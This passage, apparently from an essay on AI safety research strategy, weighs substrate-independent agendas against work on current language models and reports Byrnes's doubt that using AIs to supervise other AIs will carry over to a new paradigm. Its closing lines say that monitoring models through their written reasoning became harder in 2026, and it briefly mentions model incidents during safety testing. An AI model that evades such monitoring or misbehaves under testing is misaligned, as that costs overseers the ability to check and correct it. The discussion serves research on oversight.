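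Substrate-independent approaches address the possibility that future AI will not run as large tables of numbers on graphics chips. If it ran on brain-like hardware instead, probes and steering might have nothing to work on. A research agenda called High Actuation Spaces therefore aims to describe a system's goals in terms that don't depend on how it computes, partly with category theory, a very general branch of mathematics. But a description general enough to fit any system may reveal little about a particular one, and the agenda has yet to produce a tool that developers could use.

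### Betting on current models

The case for working mainly on current models is strong. These models are the ones now causing incidents, including one during the AI Security Institute's own testing. Experiments on them give quick feedback and can produce usable tools. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, they will probably descend from these models, and a theory that takes 20 years to develop would come too late.

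Byrnes questions how much of this work will remain useful. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that using AIs to help supervise other AIs, a popular plan today, is unlikely to help in the next paradigm. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* argues for starting safety research now, despite the argument that it will be easier when people know more about the AI in question. If a new kind of AI developed quickly, there might be little time to do the research after it appeared. Experiments also provide feedback only about dangers that current models can show.

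The history of machine learning gives this reply some support. Computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed features within about two years of 2012, and a safety tool built to inspect those features would have become useless almost as quickly. But we can't use past changes of method to predict when the next one will come. They are also a biased sample, because a history of dominant methods concentrates on those that were later replaced. Some changes have been gradual, and the early experiments with Mamba suggest that parts of interpretability could still work after a change of method.

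The dispute also concerns changes in language models themselves, as well as their possible replacement. In 2026, while language models still led the field, it became harder to monitor models through their written reasoning, partly because they had become better at predicting text.
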